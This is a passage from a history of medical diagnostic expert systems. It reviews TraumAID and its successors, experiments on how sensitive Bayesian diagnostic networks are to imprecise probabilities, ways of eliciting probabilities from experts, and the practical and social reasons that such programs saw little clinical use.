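Version 1.0 also had trouble using results from tests it hadn't recommended. For a patient in shock, it recommended testing for tamponade by drawing fluid through a needle rather than by ultrasound. Its rules therefore ignored ultrasound results for patients in shock, even if a doctor had already done the scan. A Bayesian program would not have had this problem, because a probability table stores what a result implies regardless of why the test was done.

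### Separating reasoning from planning

TraumAID 2.0 divided the work between a reasoner, which used rules to decide what the doctor needed to find out or treat, and a planner, which decided how to do it:

1. The reasoner turns the findings into a list of goals, such as ruling out a collapsed left lung.
2. The planner puts goals that concern shock first. It sorts the rest by the usual priorities of trauma care, starting with the airway and then the circulation.
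3. For each goal that the plan does not yet meet, the planner adds the preferred procedure, unless something about the patient or the available equipment rules it out. It groups procedures by where they take place, from the emergency room to the operating room.
4. The planner checks the first two procedures for savings, such as one test that could replace both.
5. The doctor carries out a step or two and reports the results, and the cycle starts again.

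Webber and colleagues give the example of a man with one knife wound at the base of the neck on the left and another low on the right side of the chest. The reasoner sets four goals: to check each lung for collapse, to check the artery beneath the left collarbone, and to look for an abdominal injury. One chest X-ray covers both lungs, so the plan has three steps. The chest X-ray comes first, then a washout of the abdomen to look for blood, then an X-ray of the artery using dye. When the first X-ray shows that the right lung has collapsed, the planner puts a chest tube at the top of the list. Once the tube is in, the planner adds another X-ray to check its position.

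The 1990 planner still could not identify some ways to combine tests. This patient, for example, was already going to have dye for the artery X-ray, so a CT scan could have used the same dye and replaced the washout.

The planner also took account of urgency. If the patient was in shock, it chose the needle test for tamponade, which is invasive but quick. Otherwise it chose ultrasound, which is slower but noninvasive. Horvitz and Seiver's method would have compared the minutes lost to ultrasound with the risk of the needle. TraumAID had only two categories, urgent and not urgent, so its builders did not have to elicit utilities, but it treated a patient in shock with minutes to live the same as one with an hour.

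By 1990 the program had taken more than five years of work, and Webber and colleagues expected to spend another five validating it, broadening its coverage and replacing its makeshift rules. Like INTERNIST-1, it did without a probability table, but collecting its knowledge was still slow.

### TraumAID's plans and actual care

The best evidence on TraumAID comes from *Computer-generated trauma management plans* (Clarke, Hayward and colleagues, 2002), a study of 97 consecutive patients at an American teaching hospital over 15 months. The chief residents could use the program while treating a patient, and they recorded whether it changed what they did. Three other trauma surgeons later judged the care given and the program's plans without knowing which was which.

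| Outcome | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Patients in the series | 97 |
| Patients for whom the residents used the program | 40 |
| Patients whose care the residents changed as a result | 5 |
| Patients with an adverse outcome | 10 |
| Adverse outcomes that better care might have avoided | 2 |
| Cases that a judge had originally managed | 31 |
| Of those 31, cases in which the judge preferred the program's plan | 25 |

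The judges considered none of the five changes an error, and they found the program's plans acceptable for both patients with potentially avoidable outcomes. They preferred the program's plans to their own earlier care by 25 to 6, a margin that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But a plan on paper has an advantage over real care, which people have to carry out in a hurry, often at night.

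The study provides much less evidence about benefit to patients. The program altered care about once every three months, and two avoidable outcomes are too few to show whether it could save lives. The residents also did not use it for 57 of the 97 patients. A missing or inaccurate probability table can't explain that, since TraumAID had no such table and experts liked its plans.

### Commenting on the doctor's plan

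Abigail Gertner, a doctoral student of Webber's, studied how the program could influence what doctors did. The introduction to Gertner (1996), *Critiquing*, includes the heading "The Problem: Getting Doctors to Use Computers". Her answer was TraumaTIQ, an interface that takes in what the doctor intends to do and comments only if it finds something wrong. TraumAID 1.0 already had a simple version of this interface, but it could criticise only final diagnoses and treatments, which the doctor had to enter through a series of menus.

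Gertner compares the interface to a senior doctor watching a resident treat a patient who is in shock from a gunshot wound to the abdomen. The resident decides on a CT scan. The senior doctor points out that an X-ray would give the same information faster, and that the resident should also X-ray the chest in case the bullet travelled upwards. To make comments like these, TraumaTIQ works in three stages:

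1. It infers from the doctor's orders which goals the doctor is pursuing.
2. It compares the orders with TraumAID's plan, looking for omissions, unnecessary procedures, poor choices between procedures and steps in the wrong order. It estimates the harm of each error to decide which ones matter.
3. It writes a short comment with a reason.

The second stage added a rough form of utility, which the project had avoided until then. A doctor who sees few stab wounds might get several comments, while an expert might get none.

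Gertner tested TraumaTIQ on 97 actual management plans, probably from the same patients as the 2002 study. *On-line assurance in the initial definitive management of multiple trauma* (Gertner, Webber and colleagues, 1997) describes the evaluation again, and all five people who wrote the 2002 study also co-wrote this paper. TraumaTIQ made 70 per cent of the comments that at least two of three trauma experts had made, but 48 per cent of those that only one had made. These percentages don't count false alarms, which could lead a busy team to ignore the comments. The comparison was also retrospective, so it couldn't show whether doctors would act on TraumaTIQ's comments.

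If the patients were the same, the 15 months of recorded use ended before March 1996, the date of Gertner's dissertation. It isn't clear when the trauma centre stopped using TraumAID, or whether any other hospital adopted it for routine care.

### TraumaSCAN-Web and probabilities learned from patients

Clarke and Webber later turned to probability themselves. In *Using Bayesian networks for diagnostic reasoning in penetrating injury assessment*, Ogunyemi, Clarke and Webber describe TraumaSCAN, which used a belief network to reason about gunshot wounds. Its successor, TraumaSCAN-Web, used a three-dimensional model of the body to work out which organs a bullet or blade might have hit. An expert supplied the probabilities for its network. An entry wound seldom reveals a bullet's exact path, so it makes sense to give several organs some probability of injury instead of writing a firm rule for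 each.

*Evaluating the Discriminatory Power of a Computer-based System* reports results for TraumaSCAN-Web on 80 gunshot and 114 stab cases with known diagnoses. It uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of an injury to a random patient who has it than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For gunshot wounds, the AUC ranged from 0.519 for pericardial tamponade to 0.975 for injury to the right kidney. For stab wounds, it ranged from 0.701 for intestinal injury to 1.000 for injury to the windpipe. The extremes are probably unreliable, since some injuries must have been rare in so few patients. AUC also measures only ranking, so a program can score well even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

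Ahmed, Matheny and colleagues (2009), in *A comparison of methods for assessing penetrating trauma on retrospective multi-center data*, then tested whether patient data could replace the expert's numbers. They kept a network structure defined by experts but learned its probabilities from 637 gunshot and stab cases at three hospitals. They divided the cases into ten parts and tested each part with probabilities learned from the other nine, so the network was never tested on patients it had learned from. They tested one version of the network with wound positions and one without.

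| | With wound positions | Without wound positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions with an AUC above 0.90 | 16 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Conditions with an AUC above 0.75 | 21 of 23 | 20 of 23 |

Wound positions made little difference, which is surprising because much of TraumaSCAN-Web's design dealt with the path of the bullet or blade. Ahmed and colleagues also compared the learned networks with TraumaSCAN-Web on the 194 earlier cases and concluded that the learned networks were as accurate or better for 23 of the 24 conditions. The comparison supports a somewhat weaker claim, because they reported two exceptions, injuries to the diaphragm and to the heart. The earlier study had also found only 19 of TraumaSCAN-Web's conditions among those 194 patients, and an AUC cannot be calculated for an injury that no patient has.

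Even so, the study suggests that data from a few hundred cases could replace the expert's numbers. It doesn't show that data could replace the expert altogether, because the learned networks kept the expert's structure. It also doesn't show that the expert's numbers were bad, because "as accurate or better" includes ties, and TraumaSCAN-Web differed from the learned networks in its geometry as well as its probabilities. The Leeds comparison of clinicians' estimates with survey data was a cleaner test because only the numbers changed, and the estimates did significantly worse.

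Learning the probabilities removed the work of eliciting them but required complete records with known diagnoses from three hospitals, and it did not by itself bring the program into use. According to Grantome, the grant behind these studies was for evaluating TraumaSCAN-Web on past cases and assessing its value for teaching. Neither TraumaSCAN-Web nor the learned networks seem to have guided patient care. A later trauma program without a probability table did reach a randomised trial. In *Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support*, FitzGerald, Cameron and colleagues (2011) tested its computer prompts, which were based on standard treatment algorithms.

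## How exact the probabilities have to be

Replacing an expert's probabilities with learned ones made little difference to how well the trauma networks ranked injuries, possibly because a diagnosis seldom depends on the exact numbers. If that is true in general, an expert could give quick, rough estimates, and elicitation would be less of an obstacle than the usual explanation supposes. An early hint of this came from an analysis of MYCIN. According to Ng and Abramson's *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (1990), that analysis found that the program usually reached the same diagnoses with its certainty factors switched off.

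### Random noise in a liver-disease network

Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, deliberately damaged the probabilities of a network and measured how much worse its diagnoses became. They used CPCS, a network of 365 variables for liver and bile disease drawn from QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1. A companion paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996), describes the noise experiment:

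1. The full network was too large to calculate with, so the researchers cut out three smaller ones, with two, three and four diseases and 42, 146 and 245 variables.
2. They used the full network to generate artificial patients, whose true diseases they therefore knew. They revealed each patient's findings in five stages, from the first complaints to biopsies.
3. They added random noise to one kind of probability at a time: the links (the chance that a disease causes a finding), the leaks (the chance that a finding occurs without any of the diseases) or the priors.
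4. They made ten noisy copies of each network for each kind of probability and each level of noise, 270 in all, and ran the patients through every copy.

To add the noise, they converted each probability p to the logarithm of its odds, log₁₀[p ÷ (1 − p)], added a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, and converted the result back. This keeps every probability between 0 and 1. They set σ to 1, 2 and 3. When σ is 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by 10, so a probability of 0.80 becomes about 0.98 or 0.29. When σ is 3, the factor is 1,000.

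The score was the average probability that a network assigned to each disease's true state, present or absent. Without noise, and with all the findings revealed, it was 0.978. Even such heavy noise reduced the score only modestly, though noise in the leaks and priors did much more harm at the highest level. Noise in the links did the most damage overall, mainly by making the networks miss diseases that were present. This happened because underestimating a link loses more evidence than overestimating it gains. Under noisy-OR, a finding with a link of 0.5 and a leak of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the disease by about 50. Raising the link to 0.9 increases that factor to 90, while lowering it to 0.1 reduces the factor to 11.

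### Why the scores held up

With enough findings, the final probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and an error in one number barely changes them. For example, suppose that for the patient with a sore throat, a fever and swollen glands, an expert halves the probability of swollen glands in mononucleosis, from 0.70 to 0.35. Suppose also that a blood test can show abnormal white cells, which occur in 80 per cent of patients with mononucleosis and 5 per cent of those with either of the other diseases.

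| Findings | Probability of swollen glands in mononucleosis | Mononucleosis | Viral infection | Strep throat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fever and swollen glands | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Fever and swollen glands | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus abnormal white cells | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| The same, plus abnormal white cells | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

With two findings, the error changes the leading diagnosis. With the blood test as well, mononucleosis stays far ahead.

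The other reason is less reassuring, because it lies in the scoring method. Suppose 70 per cent of patients with certain findings have a disease. One program gives all of them a probability of 0.7. Another gives half of them, chosen at random, a probability of 1 and the rest 0.4. Both give the correct answer an average probability of 0.58, so they score the same. But a doctor who trusted the second program would be certain of the disease in half the patients, 30 per cent of whom didn't have it. Henrion and colleagues argued that only the average should matter over many cases. That is hard to accept if doctors act on the probability for each patient.

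*Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* (Kipersztok and Wang, 2001) raised a different objection, that differences in sensitivity may be valid only while the noisy values cluster around a single peak. All three noise levels had a σ of 1 or more, at which most values pile up near 0 and 1, so none met this condition. The objection weakens the comparison between links, leaks and priors more than the general finding, since a network that tolerates extreme noise should tolerate milder noise too.

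### Pathfinder and HEPAR II

Ng and Abramson tested Pathfinder on 60 classic cases with known diagnoses and counted how often the correct disease came first. In 1990 they added noise directly to the conditional probabilities, and the program seemed extremely fragile. After suggestions from other researchers, they ran a follow-up study (Ng and Abramson, 1991) that left probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged and added the noise to the log-odds instead.

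| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct in 1990, noise added to the probabilities | Correct in 1991, noise added to the log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 98% | 98% |
| 0.005 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 90% |

Ng and Abramson called it a mistake to have varied the probabilities of zero and one, which stand for certainty. The variation also distorted small probabilities. An error of 0.005 barely changes a probability of 0.5, but it can turn 0.001 into 0.006.

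The second result is weaker support for rough numbers than it looks, because the errors tested were small. Ng and Abramson used natural logarithms, so their 0.25 means a typical error in the odds of only 28 per cent, compared with a factor of 10 at the lowest level in the CPCS experiment. Even the 28 per cent error lowered Pathfinder's performance by 8 percentage points. When they replaced the conditional probabilities with random ones, the program could hardly tell diseases apart, so a good graph was not enough. Errors also affected some diseases more than others. Pathfinder recognised hairy cell leukaemia entirely by its hairy cells, and an error in that one feature could make it miss the diagnosis.

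Agnieszka Oniśko's HEPAR II network, which covers 11 liver diseases with 70 variables, allowed a test on real patients. Oniśko spent about 50 hours interviewing three experts to draw the graph, then calculated the 2,139 probabilities from 699 patient records kept by a Warsaw clinic. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024), Oniśko and Druzdzel first repeated the CPCS experiment on HEPAR II. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose with the noise, probably because noise tends to raise the diseases' low priors. But in individual patients, the noise changed which disease ranked as most probable.

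They then counted correct leading diagnoses in HEPAR II and seven smaller medical networks. Accuracy fell in all eight as the noise increased, but the loss was minimal while σ was below about 0.2. At σ = 0.2, a typical error changes the odds by a factor of 1.6, which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.39 or 0.61. Many careful estimates would be that close. But a clinician who says 0.90 when the true figure is 0.60, as in the appendicitis example, has the odds wrong by a factor of six.

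Oniśko and Druzdzel thought their result disagreed with the CPCS result mainly because the scoring was different. The networks also differed, since CPCS used noisy-OR throughout and only about half of HEPAR II could be approximated that way.

### The damage done by false zeros

Oniśko and Druzdzel rounded HEPAR II's probabilities more and more coarsely in an earlier paper, *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy of Medical Diagnostic Systems* (2011). In one version they kept the zeros that rounding produced, and in another they replaced those zeros with a very small number, such as 0.001.

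| Probabilities rounded to | Zeros in the table | Correct, zeros kept | Correct, zeros replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps of 0.01 | 116 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Steps of 0.1 | 400 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Steps of 0.2 | 605 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 1,056 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 or 1 | 1,453 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding to the nearest tenth halved the accuracy, and almost all of the loss came from small probabilities that were rounded to zero. Zeros that Nathwani had assigned too hastily did similar damage to Pathfinder. A builder can prevent most of this damage without asking the expert more questions, by storing a zero only when the combination is impossible.

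With the zeros replaced, the network still made 80 per cent as many correct diagnoses when every probability was rounded to almost 0 or almost 1. Rounding is a milder error than large random noise, though, because it can exaggerate how common a finding is but doesn't turn a rare finding into a common one.

### Errors in the same direction

Errors in an expert's probabilities partly cancel if they are random, but can accumulate if they share a cause. Suppose a patient has ten independent findings, and the expert's likelihood ratio for each is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, the final odds are typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If all ten errors favour the same disease, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This might happen, for example, if a specialist who sees mostly severe cases overestimates how often the disease produces each sign.

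An expert's errors are dangerous when they affect some diseases more than others. If the expert doubles the probability of a finding in every disease, the presence of that finding still favours the same diseases to the same degree.

Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied systematic biases. Oniśko and Druzdzel simulated two. For overconfidence, they made the smallest probability in each set smaller and the largest one larger. For underconfidence, they moved both the other way. Overconfidence did less harm than random noise in all eight networks, and underconfidence did more. This is good news for elicitation, since experts tend to be overconfident. But the simulated errors were sometimes too large to count as underconfidence. With σ at 1, a probability of 0.90 falls below 0.50 about a third of the time, so a common finding is treated as uncommon, whereas an underconfident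 expert would be more likely to say 0.70.

Neither simulation covers an expert who is consistently wrong about one disease. The Leeds comparison, in which clinicians' estimates did worse than survey data, included whatever biases those clinicians had, so it is a better guide to tables of expert estimates than any of the noise experiments, though it concerns only one small table.

### Ranking diseases and choosing treatment

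Henrion and colleagues also argued that treatment decisions should be at least as robust as diagnoses. This is true of many decisions, but a program can rank the diseases correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment. If missing a disease carries a loss of 100 and treating it needlessly a loss of 10, treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds 10 ÷ 110, or 0.09. Suppose the true probability is 0.12 and a harmless condition accounts for the rest. Halving one conditional probability lowers it to 0.06. The harmless condition is more probable in both cases, but the program now advises against treatment.

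The mistake is small here because the two choices are almost equally good near the threshold. The expected loss is 12 for withholding treatment and 8.8 for treating. If the true probability were 0.40 and several errors in the same direction lowered the estimate to 0.06, withholding treatment would have an expected loss of 40 instead of 6. The harmless condition would still rank first, so a test that counted only leading diagnoses would not detect the error.

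Changing a single number in a network can sometimes greatly change the probability of a diagnosis. In *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues use a small invented network in which a brain tumour or raised blood calcium can cause a coma. For a patient with raised calcium who is not in a coma, the probability of a tumour is 0.13. This depends on how often raised calcium causes a coma in patients without a tumour, which is set at 0.80 in the network. Lowering that number to 0.65 reduces the probability of a tumour to 0.08, while raising it to 0.95 increases the probability to 0.36. A builder who knows which numbers have such large effects can ask the expert to estimate those more carefully.

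### A faster way to ask

A Dutch group planned to work this way, taking rough estimates first and refining the influential ones later. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes their network for choosing treatment for cancer of the oesophagus (the gullet), built with two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The whole model needed almost 3,000 probabilities. The group began with the part used to assess how far the cancer had spread, which had 40 variables and about 1,000 probabilities. The cancer is rare in the Netherlands, so there were too few patient records to supply these numbers, and the published literature was almost no help.

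The group spent more than a year, on and off, trying standard methods of elicitation without success:

- When the specialists marked probabilities on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, they tended to space their marks attractively.
- When asked to imagine 100 patients with a particular kind of tumour, they found it difficult or impossible, because they saw so few.
- Choosing between lotteries took too long, and the imagined situations were often far-fetched or unethical.

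The group then wrote each question in plain words, such as how likely a tumour of a certain shape and length was to have reached a certain layer of the wall. Beside it they printed a vertical scale marked with numbers and words. They put "certain" near 100 per cent, "probable" near 85, "expected" near 75, "fifty-fifty" near 50, "uncertain" near 25, "improbable" near 15 and "impossible" near 0. They had chosen these positions by asking other people to judge how close in meaning each pair of words was. The specialists used "improbable" for chances of 5 per cent or less, as oncologists do with patients, but they could use the numbers on the scale to show what they meant.

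The group also found a shortcut, which it called a trend. A specialist might say that patients with ulcerating tumours were 10 per cent worse off than those with another type. If the other type's probabilities for four increasing depths of invasion were 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, the group moved a tenth of each of the first three to the next depth. The specialist's one answer thus supplied all four probabilities for ulcerating tumours: 0.18, 0.29, 0.39 and 0.14.

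The specialists now gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. With a two-hour interview every two weeks, they finished this part of the network in two months, after about ten hours of questioning. The researchers also spent some ten hours preparing for each interview. Drawing the graph for the whole model had taken about two years of two-hour interviews, held every two or three weeks, or 70 to 100 hours in all. At the new pace, all 3,000 probabilities would take no more than 20 hours. Settling the structure was a large part of the labour for Pathfinder's full version too, but here it was by far the larger part.

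In the first evaluation, the network's most probable stage, out of six, matched the recorded one in 94 of 155 patients, or 61 per cent. It did worst on the most advanced stage, and without those patients it was right in 68 per cent. The rough probabilities may have caused some of the errors, but the patient records also contained inconsistencies. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, later examined a version with 932 probabilities. Before they entered any patient's findings, only 206 of these influenced the result. Test results change which probabilities matter, so the specialists could not neglect the other 726.

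### MUNIN's calculated tables

MUNIN, a European project that began in the 1980s, had too many probabilities for even this method. It diagnosed nerve and muscle disorders from electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles. bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository* lists the full network as having 1,041 variables and 80,592 probabilities. At the Dutch specialists' pace, an expert would have needed 400 to 540 hours to supply them.

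Instead, the builders wrote models of how nerves and muscles work and used a computer to calculate the tables from them. Suppose a table gives the probability of six grades of weakness for every combination of five grades of nerve damage and five grades of muscle disease. A formula for the average weakness and its spread could produce all 150 entries from a few constants. The expert then has to judge whether the formula is right, and an error in it affects the whole table.

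*Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the expert EMG assistant MUNIN* (Rosenfalck, Andersen and colleagues, 1996) tested the program on 30 cases from seven experienced specialists. For 11 cases, the specialists made their own diagnoses and then discussed them to try to reach agreement. For the other 19, the researchers compared MUNIN's diagnosis with that of the specialist who had supplied the case. The specialists judged that MUNIN performed as well as an experienced neurophysiologist, and it handled conflicting findings and patients with several diseases well. The project had aimed for a system robust enough for clinical trials in a working laboratory. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a prototype, and the only product it lists as on the market is HUGIN, software for building other expert systems.

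## Obstacles other than the probability tables

MUNIN was not the only system that remained a prototype. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. Over the next few years, several companies and universities offered diagnostic programs with the disease profiles already filled in, so hospitals did not have to collect the numbers themselves. Van Ginneken (1999) wrote in *Diagnostic Support* that at the end of the 1990s, none of the large programs was yet widely used in internal medicine.

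Randolph Miller, who had worked on INTERNIST-1 since he was a medical student, thought this common complaint misleading. In *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, Miller (1994) pointed out that doctors everywhere already used small, specialised diagnostic programs, such as those that interpret electrocardiograms. The broad programs that a doctor consults about a whole patient had failed to spread. A good explanation of that failure must also account for the success of the electrocardiogram programs.

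### Typing in the patient

Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* that a full INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, which grew to about 5,000 terms, type it in and wait while the program worked. A doctor with six new patients a day would have spent six to nine hours on consultations with the program. Slow data entry had also been an obstacle for MYCIN.

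INTERNIST-1's successor, QMR, could answer a narrow question quickly. Given only a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red blood cell count, it listed 135 possible diagnoses, with a bacterial infection of the heart valves at the top. A thorough analysis still required a thorough description of the patient, which the doctor had usually already written on paper.

Van Ginneken considered this repeated data entry a major reason doctors did not use such programs in routine care. Family doctors in Britain and the Netherlands had computer records by 1999, but specialists mostly did not. The first data hospitals stored in structured form were age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results. Researchers therefore turned to programs that needed only these data, such as those that warn of a dangerous laboratory value or remind a doctor that a patient is due for a test.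 Somebody also had to supply medical knowledge for these programs, but much less than for a general diagnostic program, so their progress doesn't completely separate the effect of data entry from that of supplying knowledge.

Electronic records alone would not have removed the problem. Much of the information a diagnostic program needs is in free-text notes and reports, which computers of the time could not interpret as well as a clinician. The record and the program might also use terms that only partly matched. Information from the program could not simply be copied back into the record, because doctors sometimes entered a finding just to steer the program, and the patient might not have it.

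A separate program also helps only if the doctor decides to consult it. Van Ginneken noted that doctors who feel comfortable with a diagnosis don't look for help, although they may be wrong. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 10 patients in 100 but has doubts about only 4 of those 10. Even a perfect program could then correct at most 4 of the errors, unless the doctor also consulted it when the diagnosis seemed obvious.

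### Four programs and 105 difficult cases

Doctors who took the trouble to use a program also needed useful results from it. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested four programs for internal medicine: QMR, DXplain, Meditel and ILIAD, a probabilistic program from Warner's group in Utah. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered each case in each program's own vocabulary and compared the program's ranked list of diagnoses with the correct diagnosis and with a list from the experts.

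| Measure | Result across the four programs |
| --- | --- |
| Cases in which the program gave the correct diagnosis | 52% to 71% |
| Share of the program's suggestions that were relevant | 19% to 37% |
| Share of the experts' reasonable diagnoses that the program suggested | less than half, on average |
| Relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of | about 2 |

Six to eight of every ten suggestions were therefore irrelevant. The two extra diagnoses per case helped only doctors who could pick them out, and Berner and her colleagues recommended the programs only for those doctors. Jerome Kassirer, who had helped build the kidney program in the early 1970s, wrote the accompanying editorial. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994) gave the programs a C.

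Some of the errors came from gaps in the programs' knowledge. In *Decision Support Systems* (1995), a commentary on the study, Heathfield notes that the programs' knowledge bases contained between 73 and 91 per cent of the correct diagnoses. Three diagnoses were missing from all four programs, and in nine cases no program gave the right answer. Better probabilities can't help a program find a disease that its knowledge base doesn't contain. An expert would have to write the missing profile, and most of that work isn't estimating probabilities.

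No program was best on every measure, so the test gives no reason to think that programs with true probabilities were generally better or worse than programs with scores.

### How much a consultation changed

Berner's team tested the programs on their own. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested people using ILIAD or QMR. The 216 participants were faculty physicians, senior residents and final-year medical students, in equal numbers, from three academic medical centres that had not developed either program. After training, each participant worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases, first alone and then with one of the programs, and gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses both times.

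The correct diagnosis was on the participants' lists in 39.5 per cent of cases before the consultation and 45.4 per cent afterwards. The consultation led participants to add the correct diagnosis in some cases and drop it in others, for a net gain of about 6 percentage points.

| Correct diagnosis on the list | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Before the consultation | 764 |
| Added during the consultation | 232 |
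| Dropped during the consultation | 117 |
| After the consultation | 879 |

Participants gained two correct diagnoses for every one they lost. Those who had missed the diagnosis found it with the program's help about 20 per cent of the time, but those who already had it dropped it about 15 per cent of the time. A doctor who can't tell beforehand whether a gain or a loss is more likely has only a modest reason to spend time on the program.

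Some of the gain may also have come from thinking about the cases again, because no control group did so without a program. On the other hand, the cases were hard, and the students gained more than the residents and faculty did. A program might be more useful to inexperienced doctors than the average gain suggests, as in the Leeds multi-centre trial, where most users were junior.

QMR raised its users' scores for diagnostic quality by 0.45 standard deviations, while ILIAD raised its users' scores by 0.20. ILIAD calculated probabilities and covered 920 diseases. QMR covered 623 and still used INTERNIST-1's five-point scales. The result makes it hard to argue that the lack of a proper probability table held back QMR's users. It doesn't show that five-point scales are better than probabilities, because the programs also had different interfaces and different users.

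### The program as oracle

QMR developers Miller and Masarie argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) that early developers had chosen too ambitious a model of how a program should help, and that this had contributed to the programs' lack of acceptance. In the "Greek oracle" model, the doctor enters all the facts of a case, answers the program's questions and waits for a diagnosis. INTERNIST-1, their own earlier system, worked like this, as did MYCIN and Gorry's program.

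The oracle model assumes that a doctor with a difficult case needs someone else to solve it. Miller and his colleagues came to realise that most clinicians can still do some of the diagnosis in a hard case and usually want help with one part of it. QMR therefore let the doctor ask which diseases could explain two or three puzzling findings together, what to check next to confirm a suspected diagnosis, or which findings that diagnosis left unexplained. QMR kept INTERNIST-1's knowledge base but rebuilt everything around it, which suggests that the supply of medical knowledge was not INTERNIST-1's only problem.

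The new design created its own difficulty because doctors didn't know what to ask. The team gave free copies of QMR to physicians who attended a tutorial of three half-days at the American College of Physicians' annual meeting. Before the tutorial, the physicians expected functions that the program lacked and had not imagined many that it had. Even very capable clinicians needed more than an hour's lecture with a demonstration. They had to enter their own cases with an experienced user beside them.

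QMR went on sale after 1990, and sales eventually faltered. Miller hypothesizes that buyers' training had not prepared them well enough to keep using it. That fits what the team saw at the tutorials, but it's a developer's explanation and favorable to the program. Berner's and Friedman's studies suggest that some well-trained users may instead have tried QMR and decided it wasn't worth the time.

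### What clinicians needed

In *Philosophies for the Design and Development of Clinical Decision-Support Systems*, Heathfield and Wyatt (1993) criticised the whole field for giving little weight to practical matters. They examined what motivated developers and what the intended users thought, and proposed that every project begin with an analysis of requirements, in which developers would find out what clinicians have trouble with before deciding what to build.

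Thirteen years later, Wyatt repeated the complaint. In *Decision tools in health care*, Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006) wrote that some developers built advanced systems without first determining whether there was a clinical need. They gave the Leeds program as an example of one that had failed to last, and reported that after decades of development and testing it was "scarcely used today". The example fits their argument poorly, because de Dombal's group had chosen a common problem that doctors often got wrong.

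Liu and colleagues also discussed a review by Garg and others of 100 controlled trials of decision-support programs. About two-thirds of the programs had improved care or decisions. For the remaining third, Liu and colleagues suggested five possible reasons:

1. Clinicians did not use the program, for example because it was slow, had no link to the patient's record or went against local custom.
2. The advice came too late or was hard to understand.
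3. The advice did not convince the clinicians, perhaps because it was inaccurate or badly worded.
4. The clinicians accepted the advice but could not act on it, for example because the drug was too expensive.
5. The clinicians were already doing as well as circumstances allowed.

Bad probabilities could contribute to the third item but not to the others. Liu and colleagues listed possible reasons for failure without counting how many programs had failed for each, so the list can't show that the third was less important than the rest.

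Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent years watching researchers build expert systems, questioned what they meant by knowledge. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she described how they relied on interviews with experts and seldom watched those experts at work. They collected what an expert could put into words and missed much of what people did without thinking, including how they worked with colleagues. She thought the builders had partly created the bottleneck themselves by defining knowledge as something an interviewer could extract from one person's head. The pathologist who supplied Pathfinder's numbers could state his probabilities well, so her criticism applies less to the probability table than to matters outside it, such as how other pathologists would read the slides.

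Marc Berg, a Dutch sociologist with medical training, studied the Leeds program among others for *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997). He argued that such a tool works only if people reorganise their work around it. Doctors have to examine patients in a standard way, use words with fixed meanings and record their findings at a set point, while the builders narrow the tool to suit what the hospital can manage. The eight-hospital trial supports this, since forms and training accounted for much of the improvement there. On this view, even a good probability table can't be used in a new hospital unless the staff also adopt the habits that make its numbers apply.

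Historians have asked why builders saw diagnosis as a computing problem. Greene and Lea (2019), in *Digital Futures Past*, quote the inventor Vladimir Zworykin, who warned in 1964 that medical information had become "far too large to be encompassed by the memory of any single man". That view leads naturally to filling a computer with disease profiles. But some errors came from observation rather than memory. Pathfinder's users misread features under the microscope, and the Salt Lake City resident misheard murmurs. Andrew Lea's *Digitizing Diagnosis* (2023) treats the early programs as part of a wider argument about what a disease is and how much of diagnosis a doctor can hand over to a machine.

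### Trust and responsibility

Doctors might also refuse advice they can't check. Van Ginneken wrote that physicians did not want a "black box" that produced a diagnosis without an explanation, and that some might feel such a program devalued their skills. Neural networks were a partial test of this, because they learn from examples and need no expert to supply numbers. Several performed comparably to experts, but according to van Ginneken they did not succeed in fields where explanation mattered.

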